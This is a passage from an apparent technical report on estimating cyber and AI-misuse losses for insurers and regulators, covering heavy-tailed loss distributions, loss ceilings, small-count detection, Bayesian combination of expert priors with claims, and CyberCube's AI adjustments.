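The data are also consistent with a finite mean. Malavasi and colleagues tested the full set of losses of each type and could not reject the lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, for 11 of the 14 types. The largest losses, which most influence the tail estimate, are among the least reliable. Peters and colleagues warn that recorded losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that companies may never pay them in full. When they left out the largest losses, the estimated tail index still varied with how many they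 left out.

The French result depends on the method too. Dacorogna and colleagues used an algorithm that fits the whole distribution and picks the threshold automatically. It gave an index of 1.24, with a range of 1.21 to 1.26. But they also fitted the losses above the threshold by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. That gave 1.02, with a range of 0.97 to 1.08, so it doesn't rule out an infinite mean. Hill's method gave 1.04. (The interval printed for the Hill estimate is about ten times too wide for the paper's own formula, which puts the index between roughly 1.0 and 1.1.)

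They prefer 1.24 because the other two curves overestimate the largest losses. The first fit implies that losses above the threshold average about €52,000, while the maximum-likelihood fit implies about €490,000. Losses in the record total €212 million, so the 2,994 above the threshold can't have averaged more than €71,000. Most of the €490,000 average comes from losses far larger than any that victims reported.

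Differences between the victims probably also explain part of the disagreement. Few individuals have millions of euros to lose, and the largest French complaint was for €8 million. Advisen's data also rely on losses becoming public, which happens more often with large ones. If the probability of reporting rises by 23 percent each time the size of a loss doubles, the tail index of the recorded losses is 0.3 lower than the true index within the range where this holds. Losses with a true index of 1.2 and a finite mean would then appear to have an index of 0.9 and an infinite mean.

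Other studies of cyber losses fall between these results, including two cited in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) that found indices of 0.6 to 0.7. But *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that nobody can be certain that real data come from a distribution with an infinite mean. A calibration for company losses should allow for indices above and below 1.

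### Putting a ceiling on the loss

An expected loss can't really be infinite, because the total that can be lost is finite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain that any ceiling on losses, however high, makes the mean finite. The ceiling may not be visible in the data if all observed losses are far below it.

The simplest approach is to count every loss above a ceiling H as exactly H, as an insurer does with a policy limit. For a Pareto tail with an index other than 1, the mean is then:

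> mean = u + u × [(H ÷ u)^(1 − α) − 1] ÷ (1 − α)

Here are the results for losses above $1 million:

| Ceiling | Index 0.5 | Index 0.9 | Index 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $62 million | $11 million | $3.3 million |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $31 million | $3.5 million |
| $100 trillion | $20 billion | $54 million | $3.5 million |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | $3.5 million |

The ceiling hardly affects the mean when the index is 1.4, but when the index is 0.5, raising the ceiling from $1 billion to $100 trillion (roughly the world's annual output) multiplies the mean by more than 300. The estimate then depends largely on the analyst's guess about the ceiling.

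The right ceiling depends on whose losses the damage function covers. An insurer can use the policy limit. Dacorogna and colleagues note that reinsurers, which insure insurers, sell only limited cover when the index is 1 or less. A company's owners can lose at most what the company is worth. But a small software firm can cause its customers far more harm than the firm is worth, so a government that used that value as the ceiling would leave out most of the harm in the worst cases.

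Other models treat the ceiling differently. A truncated model assumes that losses above H can't occur at all:

> P(X > x) = [(u ÷ x)^α − (u ÷ H)^α] ÷ [1 − (u ÷ H)^α]

A tempered model sets no maximum loss, but it makes very large losses rarer than a Pareto distribution would. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) gives a practical reason for tempering: insurers may inspect the largest claims more closely and so reduce what they pay.

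Taleb and Cirillo avoid an abrupt cut-off by transforming each loss Y, where L is the smallest possible loss:

> Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) ÷ (H − L)]

Z nearly equals Y for losses far below the ceiling, but it has no upper limit. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution to Z and converts the result back into a finite mean for Y. With an index of 0.9 and a ceiling of $1 billion, the mean is $10 million, compared with $9 million for the truncated model and $11 million for the simple cap. Taleb and Cirillo state that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, but their formulas give a lower one here. The choice among these methods therefore affects the mean much less than the index or the ceiling does.

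Sometimes the data do show a ceiling. Albrecher and Beirlant found that the 15 largest annual totals for German flood losses from 1980 to 2013 were smaller than a Pareto tail would predict. They estimate a maximum annual loss of 0.28 percent of the value of the country's buildings. Cyber risk has no equivalent of a flood map to show how much a single event could affect, so an analyst usually has to assume the ceiling.

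### How long a doubling can go unnoticed

Counting severe events avoids the problem of estimating their size, but small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose severe events have occurred twice a year on average, and better AI doubles the rate to four. If events happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

> P(n events) = e^(−m) × m^n ÷ n!

Here m is the expected number of events. An analyst who wants at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm has to wait for a year with at least six events, because five or more would happen 5.3 percent of the time even at the old rate. At the new rate, the probability of six or more events in a year is only 21 percent, so the test would miss the doubling about four times out of five.

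| Years of data after the change | Expected events at the old rate | Expected events at the new rate | Events needed to detect a rise | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 41% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the old rate exactly. Waiting five years is also impractical, because METR's time horizon would, at its current pace, grow about 100,000-fold in that time.

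Statistical significance is a poor guide here, whether or not a one-year count passes the test. If the rate doubles, the analyst should expect four events in a year, but four wouldn't be significant. A count that does pass exaggerates the change, because six or more events suggest that the rate has at least tripled.

### What zero events can rule out

If no severe event has happened, the record still limits how common such events can be. The chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × exposure), which falls to 5 percent when the rate multiplied by the exposure is about three. This gives an upper bound with 95 percent confidence:

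> highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ exposure

Five years without a severe event therefore rule out rates above about 0.6 a year. If each event cost $1 billion, the expected loss could still be as high as $600 million a year. That is 30 times the $20 million in the earlier example of a rare $1 billion event.

The bound is even weaker for new AI systems, because only time spent at the relevant level of capability counts as exposure. If criminals have had a certain kind of model for three months, the absence of a disaster rules out only rates above 12 a year. Missing reports weaken it further. If a severe event had only a 50 percent chance of appearing in the record, the analyst would have to double the bound. (An analyst with a prior can combine it with the zero count instead.)

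The exposure also has to consist of independent trials. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same cloud service for a year without a major outage. Treating them as 10,000 independent trials gives a maximum rate of 0.03 percent per company per year. But if the danger is a failure of the shared service, there was only one trial, and the bound is three outages a year, however many customers the service has.

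### Many victims of one failure

Shared failures can also make annual losses vary far more in one portfolio than in another with the same expected loss. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a year, for an expected total of $10 million. If their losses are independent, about 100 companies will have a loss each year, and the total will nearly always be between $7 million and $13 million. If they all depend on one system that has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the total will be $1 billion in a year when it fails and zero in any other year. A ten-year record would have about a 90 percent chance of showing no losses.

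Actual cyber losses combine the two. To study the shared part, Henderson and colleagues used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims. They found more than 150 events that cost less than $1 billion each, which they call "cyber kittens", and four catastrophes above that level. The researchers manually checked 300 claims that the model had linked to shared events and found four wrong labels. They found no errors in another 300 that it had labelled as isolated.

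Claims don't show the full economic loss, so Henderson and colleagues measured each event's size by its number of insured victims, adjusted for how many claims their data included from each year. They found that a power law was a plausible fit. Events became five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.70 to 0.85 if "rarer" refers to the chance of exceeding a given size. With that index, the mean size would again be infinite unless event size had a ceiling.

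They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in those five years should happen about once every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. The calculation starts from one event of the biggest size in five years. If each tenfold increase in size makes events five times rarer, the larger event is 25 times rarer and happens once every 125 years. If each tenfold increase makes events seven times rarer, the interval is 245 years.

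The true uncertainty is wider than that. The starting rate rests on a single event, which could have been unusually large for a five-year period. The estimate also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims, although Henderson and colleagues expect events with the same number of victims to differ in cost by as much as tenfold. The incident at CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, ranked only seventh by number of victims, behind several events that cost less.

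The result improves on fitting a curve to catastrophes alone. The best existing list has 24 catastrophes over 30 years, and only six in the last decade. Using smaller events provides much more usable data if small and large shared failures follow the same pattern.

### Why an AI catastrophe may not follow the old pattern

A power law can forecast the frequency of large events without any details about how they will happen, which Henderson and colleagues see as a strength. For AI, this is also its main weakness, because the forecast holds only if the process that produces the events stays the same.

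AI could change that process. The number of break-ins that skilled attackers can run at once has limited the size of past campaigns, and capable AI agents could remove that limit. Companies are also beginning to rely on a small number of AI models, so one faulty update, or one successful way of tricking a model, could affect every company that uses it at the same time. Something similar happened without an attacker in 2024, when a single CrowdStrike software update disabled computers at many companies. AI could also help defenders find and fix shared weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

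A change in the tail would be hard to see in ordinary claims. Suppose AI lowered the tail index from 1.4 to 0.9 without changing the number of losses above $1 million. The median of those losses would rise only from $1.6 million to $2.2 million, but losses above $1 billion would become more than 30 times as common.

Cyber records also leave out some of the harm that a severe AI accident or attack could cause. They mainly measure what security failures cost organisations, so a tail fitted to them wouldn't include deaths from a misused biological model or a failed medical system. Raising the curve's upper limit wouldn't fix this, because the missing events come from a different source of harm.

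Analysts can use scenarios when the record has no comparable event, but the estimated losses vary widely even for conventional cyberattacks. Henderson and colleagues cite a study of six extreme scenarios with losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. Pain's report includes a Lloyd's scenario in which a major attack on a financial payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion, 100 times the top of that range.

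## Combining loss records with expert estimates and testing the result

A few years of claims rarely show clearly how much AI adds to losses, so an analyst may want to use expert estimates too. Bayesian statistics provides a rule for combining the two. The analyst writes down a prior, a distribution that expresses belief about an unknown number before seeing the loss data, and then updates it with the data. The prior hardly matters when there are thousands of claims, but it can determine the result when there are only a few dozen.

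### SaferAI's models as a source of priors

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from an amateur's invoice fraud to a state's theft of missile designs. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. Each model uses the four-factor equation but starts from the number of attackers instead of potential victims.

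The baseline for ransomware against small companies shows how much judgement goes into such a model. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminals and gangs that rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 80 of the groups target companies of the right size, that 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and that about ten get in through flaws in public-facing software. For attempts per group, they calculated 150 a year from the workload, 350 from past successes and 400 from the number of ransoms a group would need to stay motivated, then settled on 200. An attack has to get through nine uncertain steps, whose probabilities multiply to 6.4 percent. With damage of about $800,000 per success, the worldwide total is:

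> 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $800,000 = $102 million a year

The figure of 350 attempts assumes that about 10 percent succeed. If the success rate is lower, the same number of past successes implies more attempts. The evidence for the number of successful attacks is therefore better than the evidence for either the number of attempts or the success rate.

The baseline is meant to describe a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Murray and colleagues argue that most of their statistics come from before criminals widely adopted AI. But the recovery cost comes from a 2025 survey, and the scam insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed were using ChatGPT daily by late 2024. If the baseline already includes some help from AI, an expert who multiplies the baseline by AI's full effect counts that help twice.

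SaferAI used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Experts estimated each factor given an AI system that could solve a particular task and all easier ones. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI invited, nine agreed to take part. They covered only the scenario of ransomware against small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different personas, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

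### What the experts and the simulations found

With the best models of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for amateur phishing. They fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the method, because their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. This lowered the average even when the most likely value barely moved.

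SaferAI published the simulated experts' figures for ransomware against small companies. The last two rows of this table follow from multiplying the most likely values:

| | Baseline | Best models of October 2025 | Both benchmarks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | about 280 | about 620 |
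| Relative to baseline | 1 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

An analyst could use these ratios, but not the dollar totals, as a rough guide when setting a prior. For October 2025 models, simulated annual losses in this one scenario range from $9 million to $1.75 billion. The totals are also worldwide, whereas an insurer's claims cover only its own customers.

The human experts expected much larger increases in total losses than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of numbers and costs were up to 70 percent lower. If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, human experts would have estimated higher losses there too. Nobody has measured the true effect, so the comparison doesn't show that the human experts were right.

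The human experts also disagreed with each other most about numbers and costs, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. On the number of attackers, the main dispute was whether a lack of technical skill is what keeps people out of ransomware. Some experts argued that joining a gang is the harder part, since the LockBit gang asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, though victims may not take threats from an unknown group seriously. Insurance claims could help settle this, because if skill is the barrier, the number of different gangs named in ransom notes should rise as AI improves.

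The experts agreed that AI could speed up the technical work, but disagreed about whether gangs would want to risk so many more attacks. They also disagreed about whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. AI could find more damaging files and write more persuasive messages, but many companies have a policy on whether to pay or hire professional negotiators.

Experts' stated uncertainty did not always reliably indicate how far their estimates were from the group's. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. An analyst should therefore make the prior wider than most individual experts' ranges.

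Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as judging which defences to strengthen first. The models leave out any improvement in defence and assume that criminals have full access to the AI system.

### Whether the benchmarks still separate models

To use these estimates for a newer model, an analyst needs its benchmark scores. The best results SaferAI used in October 2025 were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. Cybench probably no longer distinguishes the leading models, because they can now break into networks that are much harder than its tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol and both Astra models can solve every Cybench task, the factors SaferAI tied to Cybench would be the same for all three, even though only the Astra models could break into the Zero Energy test network. Scores on BountyBench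 had more room to rise, so it may remain useful for longer.

The link between benchmark scores and capability was loose even in 2025. The best system on BountyBench found five vulnerabilities, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. SaferAI took this result to mean that the system could find the 14 easiest, although it had found only two of those. The experts' estimates therefore describe a system with somewhat different abilities from the one tested.

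The last column of the table is the closest match for models that solve both benchmarks, but it can't show how much losses rise as models improve beyond that point. An analyst who switched to a harder test would have to ask the experts again.

### Combining a prior with claims

In an invented example, an insurer receives 20 ransomware claims from 10,000 policy-years before criminals use AI and 27 from 10,000 policy-years afterwards. (A policy-year is one policy in force for one year.) The ratio is 27 ÷ 20 = 1.35. The uncertainty of a ratio of counts is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale:

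> standard error = √(1/20 + 1/27) = 0.295
>
> 95 percent interval = 1.35 × e^(±1.96 × 0.295) = 0.76 to 2.41

The claims alone are therefore consistent with a fall of a quarter or a rise of 140 percent.

Suppose the analyst's prior for the ratio has a median of 2 and a 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 8. This covers both of the ratios in SaferAI's example, and it allows for AI having helped defenders more than attackers. On the logarithmic scale, the prior has a mean of 0.693 and a standard deviation of 0.707. The combined estimate is a weighted average, in which each weight is one divided by the squared standard deviation or standard error:

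> weight of claims = 1 ÷ 0.295² = 11.5
>
> weight of prior = 1 ÷ 0.707² = 2.0
>
> combined estimate = (11.5 × 0.300 + 2.0 × 0.693) ÷ 13.5 = 0.358

Since e^0.358 is 1.43, the estimated ratio rises from 1.35 to 1.43, with an interval from 0.84 to 2.44.

This still treats AI as the only thing that changed between the two periods. Companies may also have improved their backups or become more likely to report an attack. The analyst can allow for such changes by adding a standard deviation of 0.5 to the uncertainty of the claims, which means other causes could plausibly have raised or lowered claims by a factor of up to about 2.7. A wide allowance seems reasonable because the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) still considers it unclear whether the newest AI models will help or harm cyber resilience overall.

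| | Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Weight of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims alone | 1.35 | 0.76 to 2.41 | 100% |
| Claims and prior | 1.43 | 0.84 to 2.44 | 85% |
| Claims and prior, allowing for other changes | 1.58 | 0.66 to 3.81 | 60% |

The allowance raises the estimate, even though it adds no evidence that AI does harm, because it gives less weight to the claims and more to the prior, which has a higher median.

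More claims would hardly help. With 200 and 270 claims from ten times as many policies, the estimate in the last row would become 1.54, with an interval from 0.69 to 3.47. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what else changed, so a comparison that separates AI from other causes would help more.

The calculation also works only if the prior and the claims are separate evidence. If the experts had read the insurer's report before giving their estimates, the same 27 claims would count twice. The two ratios must also measure the same thing. If criminals were already using AI in the first period, the claims would show the effect of better AI, while the prior describes the effect of having AI at all.

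### Updating on a record with no losses

An insurer may have no recognised AI losses, as Resilience reported in 2026. A ratio is then impossible to calculate, but the analyst can still update a prior for the frequency. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, which has a simple updating rule:

> expected frequency = (shape + recorded losses) ÷ (prior policy-years + observed policy-years × chance of recognition)

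The shape expresses how much confidence we have in the prior mean, and dividing the shape by that mean gives the prior policy-years. If the prior mean is one loss in 100 policy-years and the shape is 1, the prior counts as 100 policy-years with one loss. After 1,000 observed policy-years without a loss, the expected frequency is 1 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or one loss in 1,100 policy-years.

If claims handlers would recognise only one AI loss in five, those 1,000 policy-years provide as much evidence as 200 with perfect recognition. The expected frequency is then 1 ÷ (100 + 200), or one in 300.

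The confidence of the prior can matter even more than the recognition rate. All three priors in this table have the same mean of one in 100:

| Shape of prior | Prior policy-years | Every AI loss recognised | One in five recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak) | 10 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 300 |
| 10 (confident) | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 120 |

If an expert says "about one in 100", the analyst therefore also has to ask how surprised the expert would be by a much lower frequency.

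A record without losses is also evidence that claims handlers may be missing AI losses. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that handlers recognise every AI loss or only one in five, and uses the prior with a shape of 1. Recording no losses in 1,000 policy-years is 3.7 times as likely if recognition is poor than if it is complete. The probability of poor recognition therefore rises from 50 to 79 percent. The expected loss frequency becomes about one in 355, much closer to the estimate under poor recognition than to the one in 1,100 under complete recognition.

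### Fitting to a single disaster

A single large loss can mislead an analyst as much as having no losses on record. Srivastava and Sah apply their breakdown of expected loss to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 90 percent chance of causing harm. Setting the expected loss equal to the actual loss of $440 million then gives a 98 percent chance that an update fails.

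But $440 million was the loss from one failed update, not the average over all updates. If the firm had made 500 updates and only this one failed, the chance of failure would be about 0.2 percent and the expected loss per update about $900,000. The 98 percent figure comes from choosing the case because it was a disaster. An analyst who calibrates to a famous AI incident also needs to count the similar systems that caused no harm.

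### Discounting old and foreign data

Some records are relevant but not fully comparable, because they come from another country or from before AI reached its present level. The analyst can give them partial weight by multiplying both their losses and their policy-years by a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a power prior.

Suppose an insurer has 4 claims from 2,000 policy-years at home, and a foreign insurer has 60 claims from 10,000:

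| Weight on foreign data | Claims | Policy-years | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 64 | 12,000 | 0.53% |

Even with a weight of 0.1, the foreign data raise the estimate by two-thirds. Discounting makes the result less certain, but it doesn't remove bias. If the foreign insurer's customers are larger, the analyst should first adjust for size and then discount for the differences that remain.

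The same applies to loss-free years. If only 200 of the 1,000 policy-years in the earlier example were recorded while today's models were in use, and the other 800 got a weight of 0.25, the total would count as 400 policy-years. The expected frequency would be one in 500 instead of one in 1,100.

For a damage function, though, old data shouldn't lose weight just because AI was weaker then. Analysts need the early years to compare losses under weak and strong AI and estimate how losses change with capability. Any discount on old data should reflect only changes that the damage function leaves out, such as new policy wording or better backups.

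### Testing predictions on later losses

A damage function that fits past losses may still predict badly, so the analyst should hold back the latest periods, calibrate on the rest and compare the predictions with the losses held back. In the companion paper on SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues count being able to check predictions against outcomes among the advantages of numerical estimates. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't visibly change, its users know they have to review it.

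Resilience's social engineering losses, calculated earlier from its published figures, allow a small test. In the three half-years to mid-2025, they were $468,000, $1.04 million and $905,000 per 100 policies. Suppose capability grew at a constant rate, and an analyst fitted a curve in which losses grow by a constant multiple with capability. Here are its predictions for the next two half-years, alongside a simple forecast that losses stay at $905,000:

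| | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from capability | $1.47 million | $2.05 million |
| Forecast of no change | $905,000 | $905,000 |
| Recorded so far | $915,000 | $626,000 |

The forecast of no change is much closer in both periods. The latest figure will probably rise as claims develop, but even if it grew by two-thirds, it would be only about half the prediction based on capability. Three data points are too few to rule out every link between capability and losses, but the curve isn't ready for use because it predicts losses less accurately than a forecast of no change.

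The analyst should also test the ranges. If a method gives 90 percent intervals, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside them. This test is weak when there are few periods. With five periods, intervals that really contain only 60 percent of outcomes still have a one-in-three chance of containing at least four of the five outcomes, which would look acceptable.

Expert estimates need a stricter test, because experts may remember what happened in the periods that the analyst held back. Language models used to simulate experts have the same problem, because their training data may include reports of any attack that happened before the data ends. The safest test is to record the predictions now and compare them with what happens later.

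### Sensitivity tables and when not to give a curve

Since the prior and the allowance for other changes are both judgements, the analyst should show how the result depends on them. Here is the ransomware example again, with three priors and three sizes of allowance:

| Prior median and 95% interval | No allowance | Allowance of 0.5 | Allowance of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5 to 2) | 1.19 (0.77 to 1.86) | 1.08 (0.60 to 1.96) | 1.03 (0.54 to 1.99) |
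| 2 (0.5 to 8) | 1.43 (0.84 to 2.44) | 1.58 (0.66 to 3.81) | 1.77 (0.56 to 5.56) |
| 5 (1.25 to 20) | 1.64 (0.96 to 2.79) | 2.29 (0.95 to 5.51) | 3.31 (1.05 to 10.4) |

Only the bottom right interval excludes a ratio of 1, the value for no AI effect. The prior in that row excludes 1 before any claims are counted, and with the largest allowance the claims get only about a third of the weight. An analyst who published only that result would appear to have found evidence of harm, but it would have come almost entirely from the experts.

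It also helps to report how much the data narrowed the prior. The upper end of the middle prior is 16 times its lower end. The claims reduce this ratio to 6 with an allowance of 0.5, but only to 10 with an allowance of 1.0. For severe losses, the table should also vary the tail index and the ceiling.

Extrapolating a curve from one of these ratios quickly widens the uncertainty. If capability rose tenfold between the two periods, the estimate of 1.58 means that claims rise by 15 percent with each doubling of capability, with an interval from a 12 percent fall to a 50 percent rise. If capability then rose another hundredfold, which takes about two years at METR's current pace, claims would be 2.5 times as frequent as in the second period, with an interval from 0.43 to 14.5. The full uncertainty is wider, because this interval leaves out the possibility that the relationship changes once models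 can do something new.

In such a case the analyst should decline to give a curve. The record can still support an estimate at the capability level it covers, or an upper bound on how often losses occur. If a regulator needs a figure for a much stronger model, it is more honest to give a scenario with stated assumptions than to extrapolate a fitted line. The analyst should also decline to give a curve when reasonable priors lead to opposite conclusions about whether losses rise or fall, or when the curve predicts held-back losses no better than a forecast of no change.

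### How insurance modellers adjust for new AI models

Insurers can't wait for a reliable curve, because they have to set prices every year. Many of them use models from CyberCube, a company that simulates cyber losses across an insurer's whole portfolio. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) responded with estimates of how far a year's results could differ from an insurer's plan. They use the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums:

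| Rise in loss ratio above plan | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% |
| 20 points | 10% |
| 30 points | Low single digits |

If an insurer planned for a loss ratio of 50 percent and losses rose by 58 percent within a year, as in the central estimate above, the ratio would reach 79 percent. A rise of about that size is unlikely under the existing settings of CyberCube's model, shown in the table, but CyberCube calls Mythos a good reason to review those settings.

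CyberCube cites 2019 as a precedent, when a serious Windows vulnerability and the spread of rented ransomware coincided with an average rise of 30 points in American loss ratios. If such a rise has a 3 percent chance each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about one in four, so 2019 neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

CyberCube's catastrophe model also has a "High" frequency mode for times when attacks become easier or attackers become less cautious. CyberCube suggests that Mythos may have caused both. An insurer can switch the mode on, but it isn't tied to a benchmark score or any other capability measure. CyberCube released this version in July 2025, nine months before the Mythos announcement, so it can't have calibrated the mode to losses from AI models like Mythos.

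For other kinds of AI loss, CyberCube has so far published categories but no frequencies or loss distributions. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts events into six families, including bad automated decisions, physical accidents and failures of AI suppliers. One obstacle to quantifying these losses is measuring exposure. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what for, and questionnaires go out of date as companies change how they use AI.

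The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* suggests that actuaries may want to revisit their frequency assumptions, including those in catastrophe models. Severity assumptions may need revision too. CyberCube's William Altman told the trade publication Artemis that AI is shortening the time between a break-in and the disruption it causes, so the cost of an interruption may come to depend more on how fast a company recovers than on its preventive controls. Insurers could test this by comparing interruption claims from customers with and without well-tested backups.

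CyberCube has a commercial interest in these estimates because it sells the models that insurers would use to measure AI risk. The estimates may still be right, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying data and code. CyberCube says 75 percent of the top 40 American and European cyber insurers use its analytics. If its adjustment for AI is too small, many of them could underprice the same risk in the same year.
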